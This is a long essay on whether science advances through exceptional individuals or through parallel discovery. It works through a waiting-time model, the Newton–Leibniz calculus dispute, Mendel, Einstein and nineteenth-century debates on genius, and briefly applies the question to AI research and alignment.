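# Exceptional individuals or parallel discovery: how science advances, and whether AI must wait for great researchers

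## The two accounts and the question that divides them

Scientists, historians and sociologists have long disagreed about how far scientific progress depends on particular people. On the great-man account, sometimes called the heroic theory, major advances depend on a few exceptional individuals and would come much later, or never, without them. On the parallel-discovery account, advances come when a field has the knowledge and tools they require, so several people are usually close to each one and no one person's absence matters much. The usual example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed independently in the seventeenth century. The same disagreement now arises about artificial intelligence (AI), where some people expect many competent researchers to solve the remaining problems and others think the solutions must wait for a few rare ones.

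### The two accounts at their strongest

The parallel-discovery account still requires people to work on a problem. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when two conditions are met. The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and an appreciable number of investigators must have turned their attention to the problem, either because society needs an answer or because developments within the science led them to it. Even when the knowledge and tools exist, a problem can stay unsolved for a long time if nobody is working on it. As evidence, Merton pointed to the historical record, where he saw thousands of cases of scientists making similar discoveries without knowing of each other's work. This happens because scientists who have never met draw on the same knowledge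 and notice the same problems.

This view allows for talent. In a remark quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about his ideas, Merton held that a scientific genius does the work of "a considerable array of other scientists". But he denied that the work would otherwise go undone.

The great-man account has few academic defenders left. The philosopher Mizrahi calls it a "defunct historiography" while arguing that Thomas Kuhn's history of scientific revolutions still relies on it. But the account could still be right about what would have happened without certain people, which is a narrower claim than hero worship. A field can have everything needed for a discovery for decades without anyone putting it together. Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory, the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry, is a common candidate for such a discovery. *Examples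 of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, tentatively suggests it in the opening post, because the closest earlier work the poster knew of, notably Harry Nyquist's, was twenty years older and had none of the core ideas.

One contributor to the LessWrong thread makes a more modest case for Shannon. He claims that Shannon opened a subfield and largely finished it in one go, a job that usually takes five to ten people between five and twenty years. He does not claim that Shannon published his two main results much before others would have. These are forum judgements, not historical research, but the modest version is useful because it is very close to what Merton conceded.

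*If Not Darwin, Who*, a popular-science article in Nautilus, observes that the most obvious candidate to replace one genius seems to be another genius. Calculus had two discoverers, and neither was an ordinary mathematician. Their case shows that mathematics could have done without either man, but not that it could have done without both.

### Four terms

Merton used *multiple* to mean a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently. For instance, Louis-Paul Cailletet and Raoul Pictet each liquefied oxygen in the same month of 1877.

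A *singleton* is a discovery with only one known independent discoverer. The spherical Earth may be one. An article quoted in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* traces the idea to Athens in the fourth century BC and argues that everyone who has held it since learned it, directly or indirectly, from Aristotle. The idea was still unknown in China when Jesuit missionaries brought it there in the sixteenth century. The example is persuasive because the rest of the world had some two thousand years to make the discovery independently. Most singletons have had no such test, because nobody can discover a result independently once it is widely known. A discovery may look unique only because other people stopped working on the problem when it was published.

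*Independence* means that the second discoverer did not learn the result, or that it was possible, from the first. For example, Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and after his death other scientists made the same discoveries independently, without access to his. Galileo's telescope of 1609 doesn't count as independent because he had heard that someone in the Netherlands had already built one. He worked out the construction himself, but knowing that a thing can be done is a large part of the help one researcher can give another.

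*Counterfactual delay* is how much later a discovery would have come without its discoverer. The delay was probably short for the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953. Based on Watson's memoir, one of the LessWrong contributors estimates that their competitors were months behind, perhaps a year. Nobody can observe a counterfactual delay, so every figure is an estimate, and this one deserves some caution because it relies on a participant's memoir.

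### Who was first, whether others would have got there, and how much later

Arguments about great scientists often shift between these three questions, but the answers can differ widely, as they do for Gregor Mendel. He published his laws of heredity in 1866, and Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported the same regularities in 1900. Hardly anyone had built on Mendel's paper in the meantime, so a contributor to *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* doubts that his achievement had much counterfactual impact. Without him, the laws would have been discovered 34 years later, but the science of genetics would have started at about the same time. To measure the effect of a researcher's absence, we should therefore ask how much later other people would have been able to use the result.

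Priority, the credit for being first, doesn't measure how far ahead of others a discoverer was. A theorem can be named after the first person to prove it whether they were ahead by a week or a century.

Agreeing that others would eventually have made the same discoveries doesn't settle how much individual scientists matter, because it leaves open how long the delay would have been. Nautilus describes a view on which the discoveries of Einstein and Darwin would have materialized anyway "sooner or later", which could mean six months or two hundred years. A believer in great men can accept this view and still think that losing Einstein would have been a disaster for physics.

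Even a short delay can matter a great deal if later work depends on the missing result. Another LessWrong contributor imagines a science that makes one important discovery a year, each worth $1 billion a year and each impossible without the one before. Whoever makes the 2025 discovery in 2024 brings every later discovery forward by a year too, which leaves the world $1 billion a year better off for as long as the sequence continues. The gain depends on that strict sequence, and if researchers can work around the missing discovery, it falls to one extra year of one discovery, or $1 billion once.

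### A model that holds both accounts

Suppose that researcher i finds a given result at a rate of h_i per year, so that the chance of i finding it in any short period is h_i times the length of the period. If the rates of everyone working on the problem add up to H, the chance that nobody has found the result after t years is e^(−Ht), and the expected wait is 1/H.

The chance that researcher i gets there first is h_i/H, which is simply i's share of the field's total rate. Call this share s. If i is absent, the total falls to (1 − s)H, and so:

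expected wait without i = (1/H) × 1/(1 − s)

If H = 0.1 per year, the expected wait is 10 years. In a field of 100 equal researchers, each has a rate of 0.001, and losing one lengthens the wait by about five weeks, to about 10.1 years. If one researcher instead accounts for half of the total rate, losing that person doubles the wait to 20 years.

| Share of the total rate held by the absent researcher | Expected wait without them | Average delay |
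|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 years | 0.1 years |
| 10% | 11.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 100 years | 90 years |

These figures are an illustration, not a published estimate for any field, but the form of the model is standard. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) uses it, with the same formula for the chance of being first, to study which problems scientists choose. The model also applies when searchers are added instead of removed. *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats parallel branches of a search as a race and finds that K comparable branches cut the expected time to the first success by a factor of roughly K.

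In these terms, the two accounts disagree about the size of s. On the great-man account, one person's share is close to 1 for the discoveries that matter most. On the parallel-discovery account, it is nearly always small. The remark about geniuses replacing geniuses points to a position in between. If two people each hold 45% of the rate and everyone else shares the last 10%, losing one of the two turns a 10-year wait into about 18 years, and losing both turns it into 100. Such a field depends heavily on having somebody of that kind, though no particular individual is indispensable.

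The formula measures a person's expected contribution before anyone knows who will succeed. Estimates made after a discovery are very different. If one of the 100 equal researchers has found the result, the other 99 would have needed another 10.1 years on average from that day without her. This counterfactual delay is long even though she is no better than the others. Her expected contribution in advance was only five weeks because she had a one in 100 chance of being the discoverer. A long delay therefore does not by itself show that the discoverer was exceptional, since it may show only that the problem was hard and she was lucky.

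That result depends on the model's odd assumption that the other 99 are no closer to the answer after years of work than on the day they began. Doraszelski (2003), writing about companies' research races, points out that this whole family of models, which goes back to 1979, makes knowledge from past research irrelevant to present effort. Watson and Crick's rivals, however, had years of partial results behind them, which is why a year is a believable figure for their delay. Where rivals accumulate partial results, the model exaggerates how long they would have taken to finish.

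The assumption of constant rates matters for a similar reason. On the parallel-discovery account, success is nearly impossible at first and becomes more likely as instruments and neighbouring results arrive. If the field's total rate climbs steadily from zero, losing a share s of it multiplies the expected wait by only 1/√(1 − s). Losing half the rate then lengthens a 10-year wait to about 14 years, compared with 20 under constant rates. The faster the rate climbs, the less any one person's absence delays the discovery.

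The model also assumes that no one learns from anyone else. A researcher who teaches, publishes half-finished ideas or shows colleagues which problems are worth attacking raises other people's rates. The share s leaves this out, so the formula understates the effect of her absence. Competition works in the opposite direction. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, scientists compare the prize for being first with the cost of taking part. A formidable rival lowers everyone else's odds of winning, so her absence might draw in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the race. Only evidence from actual fields can show which effect is larger.

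### What "waiting for exceptional researchers" means in AI

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs better on examples. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment on models, and a company with enough money can get more by buying chips and electricity. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It is a separate problem from making them more capable, since a very capable system can still pursue the wrong goal.

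The claim that AI must wait for exceptional researchers means that more compute and ordinary algorithmic progress will not be enough to reach some goal, such as matching human abilities across the board or making very capable systems reliably aligned, and that reaching it requires a new idea that very few people could have. Someone could reject this claim at several points. More compute may be enough. The missing methods may arrive as hundreds of small improvements, in which case progress has little *lumpiness*, the degree to which it comes in a few large steps. Or a large step may be necessary, but a dozen groups would take it within a year of one another.

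Whether a long wait would be bad news depends on the goal. Someone who fears capable but unaligned systems will be glad if the ideas behind greater capability come slowly, but alarmed if the ideas behind alignment do. That person may also wonder whether to stay out of capability research. In the model, if a researcher or company that accounts for a tenth of the field's total rate of discovery abstains and nobody takes their place, the expected wait grows from ten years to about eleven.

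## The calculus dispute and two harder cases, 1665 to 1916

Newton and Leibniz left enough dated papers for historians to trace how each man developed the calculus, in places almost day by day. Their case supports the parallel-discovery account only if the two men found the same thing and Leibniz did not get it from Newton.

### What mathematicians could already do

Calculus joins two old problems. One is finding the tangent to a curve, the straight line that just touches it at a point and gives its steepness there, and the other is finding the area beneath the curve. By 1665 mathematicians had partial methods for both. Johannes Kepler had calculated the volume of wine barrels in 1615, Bonaventura Cavalieri had treated an area as a stack of parallel lines, and John Wallis, in a 1656 book, had computed areas by adding up infinitely many terms. For tangents, Pierre de Fermat had a procedure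 from the 1630s that worked on many curves with algebraic equations. René Descartes had another. Guicciardini (2016), in *A brief introduction to the mathematical work of Isaac Newton*, calls it clumsy compared with the rule that the Dutch mathematician Jan Hudde contributed to the Latin edition of Descartes's book.

A few people had also seen that the two problems are inverses. If a graph plots a falling body's speed against time, the area under it gives the distance fallen, and the slope of the distance graph gives the speed. Evangelista Torricelli, Hendrik van Heuraet, Isaac Barrow and James Gregory all proved theorems of this kind about curves, though some were not published until around 1670. Nobody yet had a single procedure for finding the slope of practically any curve from its equation, or regularly reversed such a procedure to find areas.

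### Two routes, nine years apart

Newton started from a few books. In the winter of 1664–65, he extended Wallis's tables and found the binomial theorem, a formula that turns expressions such as √(1 + x) into an infinite sum of powers of x. Over the next two years he worked out a general method for finding the slopes of curves and drew up tables of curves with their slopes, which he could read in reverse to find areas. He organized these results in *The October 1666 Tract on Fluxions*, a manuscript that Cambridge University Library still holds.

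Guicciardini thinks it highly probable that Barrow's lectures at Cambridge, which already sketched the slope routine, inspired Newton's version. Newton partly conceded this in a later draft, now transcribed by The Newton Project, where he wrote that Barrow's lectures on figures generated by motion "might put me upon taking these things into consideration".

In July 1669 Barrow sent *De analysi*, Newton's short account of his infinite series, to John Collins, an amateur mathematician in London who oversaw the printing of mathematical books. Collins made copies and offered to publish it, but Newton wavered and then refused. In 1671 Newton finished a much longer treatise, which wasn't published until 1736, nine years after his death. Guicciardini judges that it would have changed the history of mathematics if it had come out in the 1670s.

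Guicciardini gives several reasons for Newton's silence. Robert Hooke and others had attacked his 1672 paper on light and colours so fiercely that he became reluctant to publish. Newton was also claiming that mathematics could bring certainty to the study of nature, so a method that relied on infinitely small quantities and guessed patterns would have been awkward to defend in public. The London book trade was also in a slump after the Great Fire. These reasons have little to do with whether mathematics was ready for the calculus.

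Leibniz came to the subject later. A visit to London in 1673 convinced him that he knew too little mathematics, so he returned to Paris to study it under Christiaan Huygens. Late that year he found that the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … gives the area of a circle whose diameter is 1. He wrote the first notes of his calculus between 25 and 29 October 1675. Kollerstrom (2012), in *The Birth of Calculus*, dates Leibniz's first use of the long S, still the sign for an integral, to 29 October. By autumn 1676, according to *The Newton Leibniz Priority Dispute*, he had the rule for differentiating whole-number powers that students now learn first, d(xⁿ) = nxⁿ⁻¹dx. He published the differential calculus in 1684 and the integral calculus in 1686.

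### What Leibniz saw

Newton wrote two letters for Leibniz in 1676, dated 13 June and 24 October, which Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, passed on. Newton shared a lot about infinite series, including the binomial theorem, but little about fluxions, his name for rates of change. He hid the central statement about them in an anagram that nobody could have solved without already knowing the answer. Augustus De Morgan, a nineteenth-century mathematician whom Kollerstrom quotes, concluded that the letters held nothing from which a reader could have built the system.

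Leibniz's second visit to London is harder to explain away. In October 1676 Collins showed him *De analysi* there without Newton's knowledge. In 1849 the scholar C. I. Gerhardt found extracts from it in Leibniz's handwriting among his papers, with notes restating some of the contents in differential notation. Newton never saw those extracts, but he suspected something of the kind. In another draft transcribed by The Newton Project, he noted Leibniz's admission that Collins had shown him some of Collins's correspondence with Newton and Gregory.

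The order of events is Leibniz's best defence. He most likely made the extracts during that visit, a year after his notes of October 1675, and he translated Newton's results into his own notation, which he must therefore already have had. Some doubt remains because a copy of *De analysi* may have reached Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus in May 1675, a few months before he came to Paris and began working with Leibniz. Some critics also accuse Leibniz of altering and back-dating papers. An early reading would matter because the tract, as Guicciardini notes, ends with a proof of the inverse relation between slopes and areas. But the historian Joseph Hofmann traced Leibniz's steps through the Paris manuscripts and found that they led from a theorem of Blaise Pascal's and a tangent rule by René-François de Sluse, not from Newton's series.

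Historians now generally accept that Newton had the calculus first and that Leibniz created it independently. Rupert Hall, who wrote the standard history of the quarrel, agreed on both points and noted how open Leibniz was. In June 1677 Leibniz answered Newton's second letter by explaining his differentials and the inverse relation outright. Hall judged that this one letter contained much more basic calculus than Newton made public anywhere before 1704.

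Their independence was limited, though. Leibniz found the method without learning it from Newton, but both men had read Descartes and studied the same Dutch and French tangent rules, and they shared correspondents. Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, describes a clearer case of independent discovery. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in formulas for sums of powers, were published in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Historians who have looked for contact between the two mathematical cultures think the discoveries were independent.

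The quarrel itself added very little evidence. The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Fatio de Duillier publicly accused Leibniz of plagiarism in 1699, and in 1712 the Royal Society, with Newton as its president, appointed a committee to investigate. Newton steered the inquiry and secretly wrote its report, which ruled in his favor. He then reviewed the report anonymously in the Society's journal, where he declared that "second inventors have no right". That rule is about priority and has no bearing on whether Leibniz needed Newton.

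### One tangent, three methods

Each method below, rewritten in fairly modern symbols, finds how steep the parabola y = x² is at the point whose horizontal coordinate is x.

Fermat looked for the place where the tangent crosses the horizontal axis. Let s be the distance from there to the foot of the point. The tangent climbs from zero to x² over the distance s, so a small step e further on its height is x²(s + e)/s. The curve's height at the same place is (x + e)². These two heights differ slightly, but Fermat treated them as equal:

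x² + x²e/s = x² + 2xe + e²

Subtracting x² from both sides and dividing by e leaves x²/s = 2x + e. Dropping e gives x²/s = 2x. The slope of the tangent is its height divided by s, which is x²/s, so the slope is 2x. At x = 3 the curve has height 9 and the tangent crosses the axis 1.5 units to the left, so the slope is 9/1.5 = 6.

Newton imagined a moving point that traces the curve. Its coordinates x and y are "fluents", or flowing quantities, and their speeds are "fluxions", which he wrote as p and q in his early papers. In a tiny moment of time o, x grows by po and y grows by qo. The point is still on the curve, so:

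y + qo = x² + 2xpo + p²o²

Subtracting y = x² and dividing by o gives q = 2xp + p²o. Newton dropped the term that still contained o, which gives q/p = 2x. At x = 3, the point rises six times as fast as it moves sideways.

Leibniz had no moving point and no time. He let x increase by an infinitely small difference dx and y by the corresponding dy:

y + dy = x² + 2x dx + (dx)²

After subtracting y = x², he could discard (dx)² as incomparably smaller than the other terms, leaving dy/dx = 2x. In practice he didn't need these steps, because the general rules in his 1684 paper included one for products, d(uv) = u dv + v du. Substituting x for both u and v gives d(x²) = 2x dx in one line.

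The three calculations are nearly the same. Each takes a small step, subtracts, divides by the step and discards any terms that still contain it. Critics later attacked a weakness that all three share, which is that the step can't be zero in the division but is treated as zero when those terms are discarded. On this problem, Fermat had everything that Newton and Leibniz had, about thirty years before Newton.

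Newton and Leibniz could do more than Fermat with harder curves and with areas. The full title of Leibniz's 1684 paper states that fractions and irrational quantities do not hinder the method, and both men could also handle curves with no polynomial equation, such as the cycloid, the path of a point on a rolling wheel. They found areas by running the slope routine in reverse. The slope of x³/3 is x², so the area under y = x² from 0 to 3 is 3³/3, or 9. Cavalieri and Wallis could also find that area, but they did so by summing the pieces of the figure. According to Guicciardini, the new step was that Newton and Leibniz immediately used the inverse relation between slopes and areas to make areas easier to calculate, whereas earlier mathematicians had proved it as a theorem about curves.

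### One discovery or two

Historians disagree about how alike the two methods were. Ivor Grattan-Guinness thought them so different that the priority dispute made no sense, but others stress that a mathematician could translate either one into the other. Newton thought in terms of motion and relied heavily on infinite series, while Leibniz thought in terms of differences and sums and wanted a notation that would make much of the reasoning mechanical. Whitty borrows the word "convergence" for cases like this, in which lines of research start in different directions and meet. Thomas Kuhn described the emergence of energy conservation as the rapid and disorderly arrival of separate elements rather than one discovery made several times, and Whitty suggests that this description might also fit the calculus.

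Kollerstrom argues that an invention is by definition a public act from which later work grows, so Newton's private manuscripts of the 1660s hardly count. He adds that *De analysi* contained no real calculus, relying partly on a 1934 biography that appeared decades before Derek Whiteside's edition of Newton's mathematical papers. That claim fits badly with the tables of slopes that Newton was compiling in 1665 and 1666. But Kollerstrom is right that having a method and sharing it with other people are separate achievements.

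In judging whether anyone was indispensable, it seems best to count the calculus as one discovery. A competent mathematician could have found the same tangents and areas with either Newton's method or Leibniz's, so either method could have replaced the other for that purpose. The two were much less interchangeable for bringing the calculus into general use.

### The delay without either man

Newton had a working method by October 1666 and Leibniz had one by October 1675. Going by those dates, calculus would have come about nine years later without Newton and no later without Leibniz. James Gregory might have shortened that delay. He had the infinite series for the arctangent in 1671, and Guicciardini singles him out among the few Europeans anywhere near Newton's level, but he died in 1675. In the waiting-time model, the length of the gap is also a matter of chance, and someone in Leibniz's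 position could as easily have taken two years or thirty.

Leibniz's absence would have set back public use of the calculus. When Guillaume de l'Hôpital published the first textbook of the differential calculus in 1696, he used Leibniz's notation, and De Morgan observed that l'Hôpital could have found nothing English to quote except a slight treatise by John Craig. In July 1700 Michel Rolle attacked the soundness of Leibniz's calculus at the Paris Academy of Sciences, and *The Peculiar Destiny of Sentiment de Monsieur Leibnitz* (2024) describes how the quarrel grew until the Academy barred polemical papers on the subject from its sessions. French mathematicians were therefore arguing over Leibniz's method four years before Newton printed a full treatise on his own. Newton's fluxions spread far more slowly. According to Guicciardini (2021), in *David Gregory's Methodus fluxionum*, the first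 systematic account of them by anyone but Newton was a manuscript that David Gregory, James's nephew, wrote in the autumn of 1694.

If Leibniz had never taken up mathematics, Newton's calculus might have appeared in print even later than it did. Wallis printed a brief account of fluxions in 1693, and Newton published a proper treatise in 1704, nine and twenty years after Leibniz's paper. Leibniz's success helped bring about both publications. Wallis had warned Newton that Newton's method was circulating on the Continent under Leibniz's name. With no rival abroad, Newton might never have published the calculus in his lifetime. But Craig, Tschirnhaus and David Gregory were all working on how to calculate areas, though at a lower level, and any of them might have provoked him. Gregory did so in 1685 by publishing his uncle's results on infinite series, after which Newton began drafting a defence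 of his own claims.

| Person absent | Delay to the idea | Delay to public use |
|---|---|---|
| Newton | About 9 years, perhaps fewer had James Gregory lived | Probably little or none |
| Leibniz | None | Roughly 10 to 20 years, possibly much longer |

These are inferences from dates, and the entry for public use without Newton assumes that Leibniz would have published in 1684 anyway. He may have hurried because he knew from the letters of 1676 that Newton was close. There is very little evidence for what would have happened without either man. James Gregory was dead, and Barrow had given up his chair in 1669. The ablest mathematicians of the next generation, the brothers Jacob and Johann Bernoulli, learned the calculus from Leibniz's papers. They might well have found it themselves, but nobody can say when.

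Newton, many people's idea of the exceptional individual, completed the calculus nine years before Leibniz, the only other person to do so. But mathematicians at large would have got the calculus at about the same time without Newton, because he would not publish it.

### Mendel and the missing readers

Unlike Newton, who chose to keep his method private, Mendel published his work, but it got almost no response. He was a friar in Brno who crossed pea plants that differed in one visible trait and counted the offspring. When he crossed plants with round seeds and plants with wrinkled seeds, all the seeds of the first generation were round. He then let the plants grown from those seeds fertilise themselves, and they produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Mendel proposed that each plant carries two hereditary factors for the trait and passes on one of them at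 random, and that the round factor masks the wrinkled one. On average, one seed in four would then receive two wrinkled factors and be wrinkled.

Anyone with a garden, patience and some knowledge of elementary probability could have done this in 1866, and probably decades earlier. Merton's first condition, that the necessary knowledge and tools exist, was therefore met long before 1900, but his second, that enough investigators have turned to the problem, was not. Most botanists who studied hybrids wanted to know whether crossing could produce new species, and ratios of seed shapes in peas did not obviously help them. By 1900 biologists had watched chromosomes separate when cells divide and were arguing over whether evolution proceeds by jumps, so a theory of separate hereditary factors now answered a question they were asking.

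A defender of the great-man account can fairly reply that this makes ripeness too easy to claim. If a field counts as unripe whenever it ignores a correct result, then no discovery could be ahead of its time. Mendel was far ahead of other people, but his lead did little to advance biology.

The rediscovery of Mendel's work is also weaker evidence for parallel discovery than it would be if all three rediscoverers had clearly worked independently. De Vries, Correns and Tschermak had all seen Mendel's paper by the time their main reports appeared in 1900. Correns said he had found the explanation himself before reading the paper, and he gave Mendel full credit. Historians still argue about whether de Vries understood his own ratios before he saw Mendel's explanation, and many doubt that Tschermak understood the theory even afterwards. By a strict standard of independence, there may have been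 only one or two rediscoverers.

That changes the estimate of the delay a little. If some of the three needed Mendel's paper to make sense of their counts, then it did speed up genetics, 34 years after it was published. It also gave biologists a finished theory to support, and the English biologist William Bateson began campaigning for it almost as soon as he read the paper in 1900. Still, several people were already making the right crosses, so without Mendel genetics would probably have started only a few years later than it did.

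### Two theories from one man

Einstein produced one theory that others had nearly reached and another that is much more likely to be a singleton. His ability can't explain the difference, since he produced both.

Einstein published special relativity in 1905. It holds that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers in uniform motion. As a result, observers who move relative to one another disagree about lengths and times. Experimenters had already failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. To account for this, Hendrik Lorentz worked out equations for converting one observer's measurements into another's. Henri Poincaré corrected them, named them the Lorentz transformations and presented them in Paris on 5 June 1905. Einstein's paper reached its journal on 30 June.

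Einstein later had no doubt that special relativity was "ripe for discovery in 1905". He said he had known only Lorentz's work of 1895, not the later papers or Poincaré's, so his own work was independent in that sense. He thought the new part was his realisation that the Lorentz transformations describe space and time in general, not just electromagnetism. Without him, physicists would have had the equations in the same month. The interpretation might have taken a few more years, since Poincaré never gave up the ether, but this is only a guess.

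General relativity, completed in November 1915, treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein began in 1907 with the thought that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann and his successors had developed. They published an outline with the wrong equations in 1913, and Einstein took another two years to find the right ones. The mathematics had been available for decades, but hardly any physicist knew it or had a reason to connect it with gravity.

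Two people came close to general relativity. One was the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, who published a theory of gravity in 1912 and improved it in 1913. His theory was consistent with special relativity and simpler than Einstein's, because it described the gravitational field with one quantity at each point instead of ten. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it too could be written in terms of curved spacetime. But the theory was wrong. It predicted that gravity does not bend light, and that the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had been unable to explain since 1859, should go in the opposite direction to the one they observed. Nordström's work was also not fully independent of Einstein's, since the two discussed the theory while Nordström was improving it.

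David Hilbert, a leading mathematician, came closer still. He heard Einstein lecture on his unfinished theory at Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and by November they were exchanging letters about their progress. Hilbert presented his version on 20 November and Einstein submitted his final equations on 25 November, so for a long time Hilbert seemed to have won by five days. In 1997, however, the historians Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel reported that the surviving printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped 6 December 1915, do not contain the explicit field equations that appear in the version printed in March 1916. Part of a page is missing from the proofs, so some scholars dispute the conclusion that Hilbert added the equations after seeing Einstein's.

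How Hilbert came to work on the problem matters much more than whether he or Einstein finished a few days earlier. He had his own elegant way of deriving equations from a single principle, and he took his theory of matter from the physicist Gustav Mie. But he took from Einstein the problem, the idea that the geometry of spacetime is the gravitational field, and the requirement that the equations hold in every coordinate system. He acknowledged this and never claimed the theory as his own. His work was not independent by the standard that rules out Galileo's telescope as an independent invention.

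How long the theory would have been delayed without Einstein therefore depends on when we suppose he died. If he had died in the autumn of 1915, Hilbert or someone else would probably have finished within months. If he had died in 1906, they would not have had his work on gravity to build on, and it is hard to name anyone else who was working towards the same theory. Physicists would still have had reason to keep looking, because they needed to reconcile gravity with special relativity and Mercury's orbit was evidence against theories like Nordström's.

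Physicists eventually found another route to general relativity. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli published equations for a type of particle that could carry a force like gravity, and others later showed that a consistent theory of such a particle leads to Einstein's equations. Stanley Deser gave a compact version of the argument in 1970. Counting from 1915, the delay would be about 25 to 55 years. But everyone who took this route already knew Einstein's equations, so without him it might have taken longer.

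## Genius against culture, 1840 to 1924

The great-man account began as a claim about history in general. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle presented it in six lectures in London in May 1840 and published them the next year as *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*. He held that world history is at bottom the history of the great men who have worked in it. His heroes included Muhammad, Dante, Luther and Napoleon, but none of the lectures was about a scientist.

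Carlyle knew the opposing view, that an age produces the great man it needs. He answered that ages have often needed a great man and gone to ruin because none came. He compared such an age to dry fuel waiting for lightning. But he had no way to tell an age ruined by the lack of a great man from one that nobody could have saved.

### Galton's families

Francis Galton used statistics to study genius in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). He called a man eminent if he had reached a position that only about one man in 4,000 attains. He picked eminent men from biographical dictionaries, obituaries and histories, then looked for other eminent men among their relatives. He reasoned that if ability were inherited, eminent men should have far more eminent relatives than other people do, and the number should fall as the relationship became more distant.

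He found both patterns. For every 100 families he studied, he counted 31 eminent fathers, 41 eminent brothers and 48 eminent sons, but only 17 eminent grandfathers and 14 eminent grandsons. After allowing for distinguished men who had no eminent relatives, he estimated that the son of a very distinguished man had about a 24 in 100 chance of becoming eminent, nearly a thousand times the rate for men in general.

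The flaw in Galton's case for inherited ability is that families share money, schools and acquaintances as well as descent. He found that more than one in nine of the English judges appointed between 1660 and 1865 was the father, son or brother of another judge, but that is to be expected in a profession where a young man needed introductions. Eminence was also rarer among more distant relatives, but this doesn't show that ability is inherited either, since a son shares more of his father's home and connections than a grandson does.

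Galton saw the objection and replied that popes had often adopted nephews or other young relatives and given them every social advantage, yet few of these men distinguished themselves. But he admitted that he had not studied the Italian families with special care. A pope's patronage is also a poor substitute for growing up in a household where people do mathematics. And even if Galton was right that ability is inherited, he had not shown that any particular piece of work needed an able person to do it.

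### Spencer's question and James's answer

In *The Study of Sociology*, the English philosopher Herbert Spencer (1873) argued that a great man is either sent by God, which is a theological claim, or has natural causes. If he has natural causes, he is a product of his society, along with its language, institutions and knowledge. His society must produce him before he can change it, and the changes he sets off really come from the conditions that produced him. James Watt, for instance, could not have built his steam engine in a tribe that had no iron.

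The American philosopher and psychologist William James, in *Great Men and their Environment* (1880), thought that this explained nothing. Suppose a man slips on his icy doorstep and dies, some months after being one of thirteen at dinner. In a sense, the whole history of the world led up to the fall, including the dinner, but putting ashes on the ice is what would help prevent another accident. Everything that happens has earlier conditions, so their existence gives us no reason to think that history would have gone the same way without the great man.

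James took his own account from Darwin. Earlier evolutionists had supposed that tall trees gave the giraffe its long neck by making it stretch. Darwin separated the question of why some animals are born with longer necks from the question of why those animals survive. The trees explain the survival, but the variation arises inside eggs and embryos, from causes that have so little to do with trees that a naturalist can treat them as accidents. James argued that great men are also such variations. The same parents in the same town can have one child who is a genius and another who is a dunce, so politics, geography and the state of knowledge can't explain the difference. Society acts afterwards, by accepting the genius, ignoring him or destroying him.

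In James's view, a great man changes the society that adopts him, much as rabbits from Europe changed New Zealand, and the society then selects differently among the people who come next. He thought that a community could go in several directions at any moment, and that the accident of who is present often decides which. If Otto von Bismarck had died in his cradle, he thought, the Germans would still have regarded themselves as a nation of unworldly scholars. He accepted that some people come too early or too late to have any effect, but thought this was usually because an earlier genius had already turned the community in another direction.

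James also accused Spencer's followers of confusing necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Grant Allen, one of them, had claimed that Greek culture was entirely the product of Greek geography. James replied that an omelette requires broken eggs, but breaking three eggs doesn't always produce an omelette. The Greeks may have needed sea trade to develop their culture, but the Phoenicians traded by sea too and didn't develop the same one. James also argued that if Shakespeare had died in infancy, social conditions would not have made another mother in Stratford give birth to a copy of him.

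James applied the argument to scientific ideas as well. He argued that a hypothesis first occurs to someone as one of many random guesses, most of them worthless, and that testing keeps the few that agree with the facts. In his view, another person with the same information would not have had the same idea, but might accept it immediately on hearing it. James also pointed out that the instruments and knowledge that supposedly make discoveries inevitable, including the yardstick, the balance and the clock, were once new ideas in somebody's head.

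James's reply to Spencer is strong because it allows great men to have causes and still makes them a separate influence on events. But it leaves open how much one person's absence would matter, which depends on how often the right variation turns up. If one trained person in a thousand would hit on a given hypothesis, a field of several thousand will probably produce it several times. In biology too, chance variation and selection have produced the same result more than once, as when birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately. Shakespeare suits James's case because no other playwright was on the way to writing *Hamlet*. Neptune, by contrast, had a definite position, which John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each calculated.

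### Kroeber and the argument from parallel cases

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917), in *The Superorganic*, used cases like Neptune to argue that individuals make no difference to the course of civilization. He agreed with Galton that mental ability is partly inherited and that inventors are unusually able people. But he argued that any large group has about the same average ability and produces geniuses at a regular rate, so ability can't explain why one period achieves more than another. Athens, for example, changed too quickly between 550 and 450 BC for a change in its people's heredity to be the cause. Kroeber also claimed that a hundred Aristotles among cave-dwellers would have added less to science than a dozen mediocre researchers in the twentieth century.

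Kroeber's main example was natural selection. Darwin had the idea in 1838 but didn't publish it for twenty years, until Alfred Russel Wallace reached it too and prompted him to. Kroeber imagined that Wallace had died at sea and that Darwin had then died of an illness before publishing. Kroeber was sure that others were close to the same idea and would have done the work almost at once.

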